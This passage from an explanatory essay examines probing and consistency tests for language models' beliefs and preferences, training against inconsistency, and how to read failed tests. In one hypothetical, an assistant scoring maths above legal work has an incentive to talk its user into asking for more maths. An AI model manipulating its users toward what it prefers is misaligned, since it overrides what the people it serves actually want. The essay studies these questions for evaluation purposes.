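The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by answering 0.5 to everything. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) explains that the other term is meant to discourage this. Its penalty is 0.01 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.5.

The constraint turned out to be much too weak. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proved that a probe can satisfy it by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal. If the question does, the probe gives the "yes" statement probability 1 and the "no" statement probability 0, and if it doesn't, the reverse. The penalty is then zero for every question, although the probe is detecting mentions of animals rather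 than truth. A real probe can do this only if the activations encode the property in a suitable form, so the proof doesn't show how often the problem arises. But in some of their experiments, the method did pick up another prominent feature instead of knowledge.

Some of the rival features are much closer to belief than animals are. If a typical internet user or a character in a story has to answer "yes" or "no", the probabilities of the two answers also add up to 1. Requiring the other axioms of probability would rule out the animals, but not the opinions of a consistent person whom the model can imitate. The penalty also cannot distinguish truth from falsehood. If the two probabilities for every question add up to 1, swapping them leaves the penalty unchanged, much as the anti-rational agent's choices match those of the rational one.

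*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) addresses the problem that the most prominent consistent feature may not be the knowledge researchers want. It groups similar activations and normalises each group separately, so that distracting features matter less. This can help with an irrelevant word in the prompt, but it is not clear how it could separate the model's own belief from one that it attributes to somebody else. Smolin and Wilder's more recent method is stricter, because a belief has to predict the model's answers and decisions across many different questions, which a feature that tracked animals would fail to do.

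### Training models to be consistent

Developers could train models for consistency as well as test for it. In the August 2026 version of *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews proposes that they generate artificial choice problems, collect a model's answers, and penalise any inconsistency. For stated probabilities, the penalty is the guaranteed loss from the best Dutch book. For purchases, it is one minus the CCEI, and for bets on uncertain events, it is one minus the similar score that Andrews devised for expected utility. The problems have no right answers, so developers don't need to supply any. Andrews prefers the CCEI to money pump indices for training because those indices can jump when a purchase changes slightly.

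He also suggests giving the model each problem in several wordings and penalizing it if its choice depends on the wording. A second model could search for problems that expose new conflicts. The theorems give this method an advantage over checking a few selected properties, because if the penalty for a set of answers is zero, no other test of those answers could find a violation of the same standard.

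Some earlier results suggest that training can reduce inconsistency in language models. Andrews cites two of them. Betz and Richardson found in 2023 that a form of self-training made the probabilities of small language models more consistent. Chandak and colleagues found in 2025 that rewarding a model for accurate forecasts also reduced its inconsistencies, although they had not targeted them. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that their ladders could also provide a training signal.

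None of this would give a model good goals. Andrews says a model could satisfy every axiom of expected utility while both its credences and its utilities were "terrible", and he wants developers to use the penalties alongside other training signals. The penalty also doesn't favour the better side of a conflict. If a model sometimes puts safety before profit and sometimes profit before safety, it can reduce the penalty to zero by always choosing safety or always choosing profit.

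Such training would probably also make a pass weaker evidence that the model has stable preferences, although this is reasoning, not an experimental result. A pass is informative to the extent that models without stable preferences would have failed. Suppose that, before such training, 90 percent of models with stable preferences would pass a test and 5 percent of other models would. A researcher who began with even odds would be about 95 percent confident after a pass that the model had stable preferences. If training raised those figures to 99 and 80 percent, the same pass would leave the researcher only about 55 percent confident. The training might also give more models stable preferences, which would justify starting with higher odds, but the pass would still add little.

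A researcher can recover some of the lost evidence by excluding entire kinds of problem from training. A model that has learned to split every budget equally between two goods incurs no penalty on budget problems. But that rule doesn't apply when the model must choose between two ready-made baskets, so if training excluded such choices, they could show whether the model has learned anything more general.

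### An objection to starting from preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) think consistent preferences should not be the standard for AI systems. Thornley asks only whether advanced systems will satisfy the axioms, while Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an agent can be rational without complete preferences. They agree with Shah that almost any behaviour maximises some utility function. They also cite a 2022 proof by Modibo Camara that, for a large class of utility functions, no agent can feasibly compute choices that satisfy the axioms. An agent with limited computing power might therefore do better by its own standards if it sometimes violated the axioms.

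They would often prefer a system that is consistent only within each task. Imagine an assistant that earns 1 point for a solved maths problem and 0.2 points for an hour's work on a legal brief, and that tries to maximise its total. It will do what its user asks, but it also has a reason to talk the user into asking for more maths. It has this incentive because its preferences are complete. A single utility function covers both tasks, so it ranks a day of maths above a day of law.

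Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose an assistant with complete preferences between two ways of spending a day on the same sequence of tasks, but no preferences between days with different sequences. It would try to write the best possible brief when the user wanted a brief, but would have no reliable tendency to influence what the user wanted. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build this in at scale. An assistant built this way would violate completeness across tasks as a safety measure.

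Their other objection is that preferences are not the source of values. People prefer one thing to another for reasons, and expected utility theory has no account of which reasons are good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would therefore hold an AI system to standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, and have the people it affects negotiate them. Someone testing an assistant against such standards would check whether it had misled or manipulated its users, and would treat a fitted utility function as indirect evidence at best.

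One difficulty is that standards such as honesty and kindness can conflict. If an assistant that has to meet both chooses differently between them in cases that are alike in every relevant way, its users have grounds for complaint. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do accept utility functions for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people are willing to weigh quality against cost, so a consistency test within such a task is compatible with their view. They would object to demanding that one ranking cover everything a system does.

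### What a failed test shows

Suppose a model would rather fund a park than a museum when both would get the same grant. It chooses the museum when the museum's grant is slightly larger, and the park again when the museum's grant is larger still. Yet it always prefers a larger grant for the museum to a smaller one. These choices conflict, and there could be several causes.

A conflict between a model's choices may be noise, which the researcher can check by repeating each question. If the conflict persists, it may depend on context. The model may choose whichever project comes first, or answer as a curator in one conversation and as a parent in another. The conflict should then disappear when the researcher looks at each order or role separately. If it does, the model has several consistent patterns of choice, and the researcher has learned which details of the situation affect its choices.

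A model with incomplete preferences could also produce this record. If it can't rank the museum against the park but has to answer, it may pick either. Thornley describes a way to distinguish this from indifference. An agent that is indifferent between two options will choose whichever one is improved, however slightly, while an agent that can't rank them may go on choosing either after a small improvement. The researcher can test for this by raising the museum's grant in steps. A model that is merely noisy should choose the museum more and more often, while one that can't rank the two may waver without any trend until the grant is large enough to make it prefer the museum. Some of the dips that Ajayi and colleagues found on their ladders could come from incomplete preferences, although it takes many trials to distinguish them from noise. Letting the model answer that it has no preference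 would also help.

The remaining possibility is that the model has no stable goal that bears on museums and parks. Evidence for this would be that its choices conflict even when order, wording and role are held fixed, whatever their values, and that no fitted function, or small mixture of such functions, predicts new choices better than chance. This evidence would apply only to the options tested. A model that contradicts itself about museums and parks may still choose profit over safety every time, and a single consistency score across all its answers could hide this.
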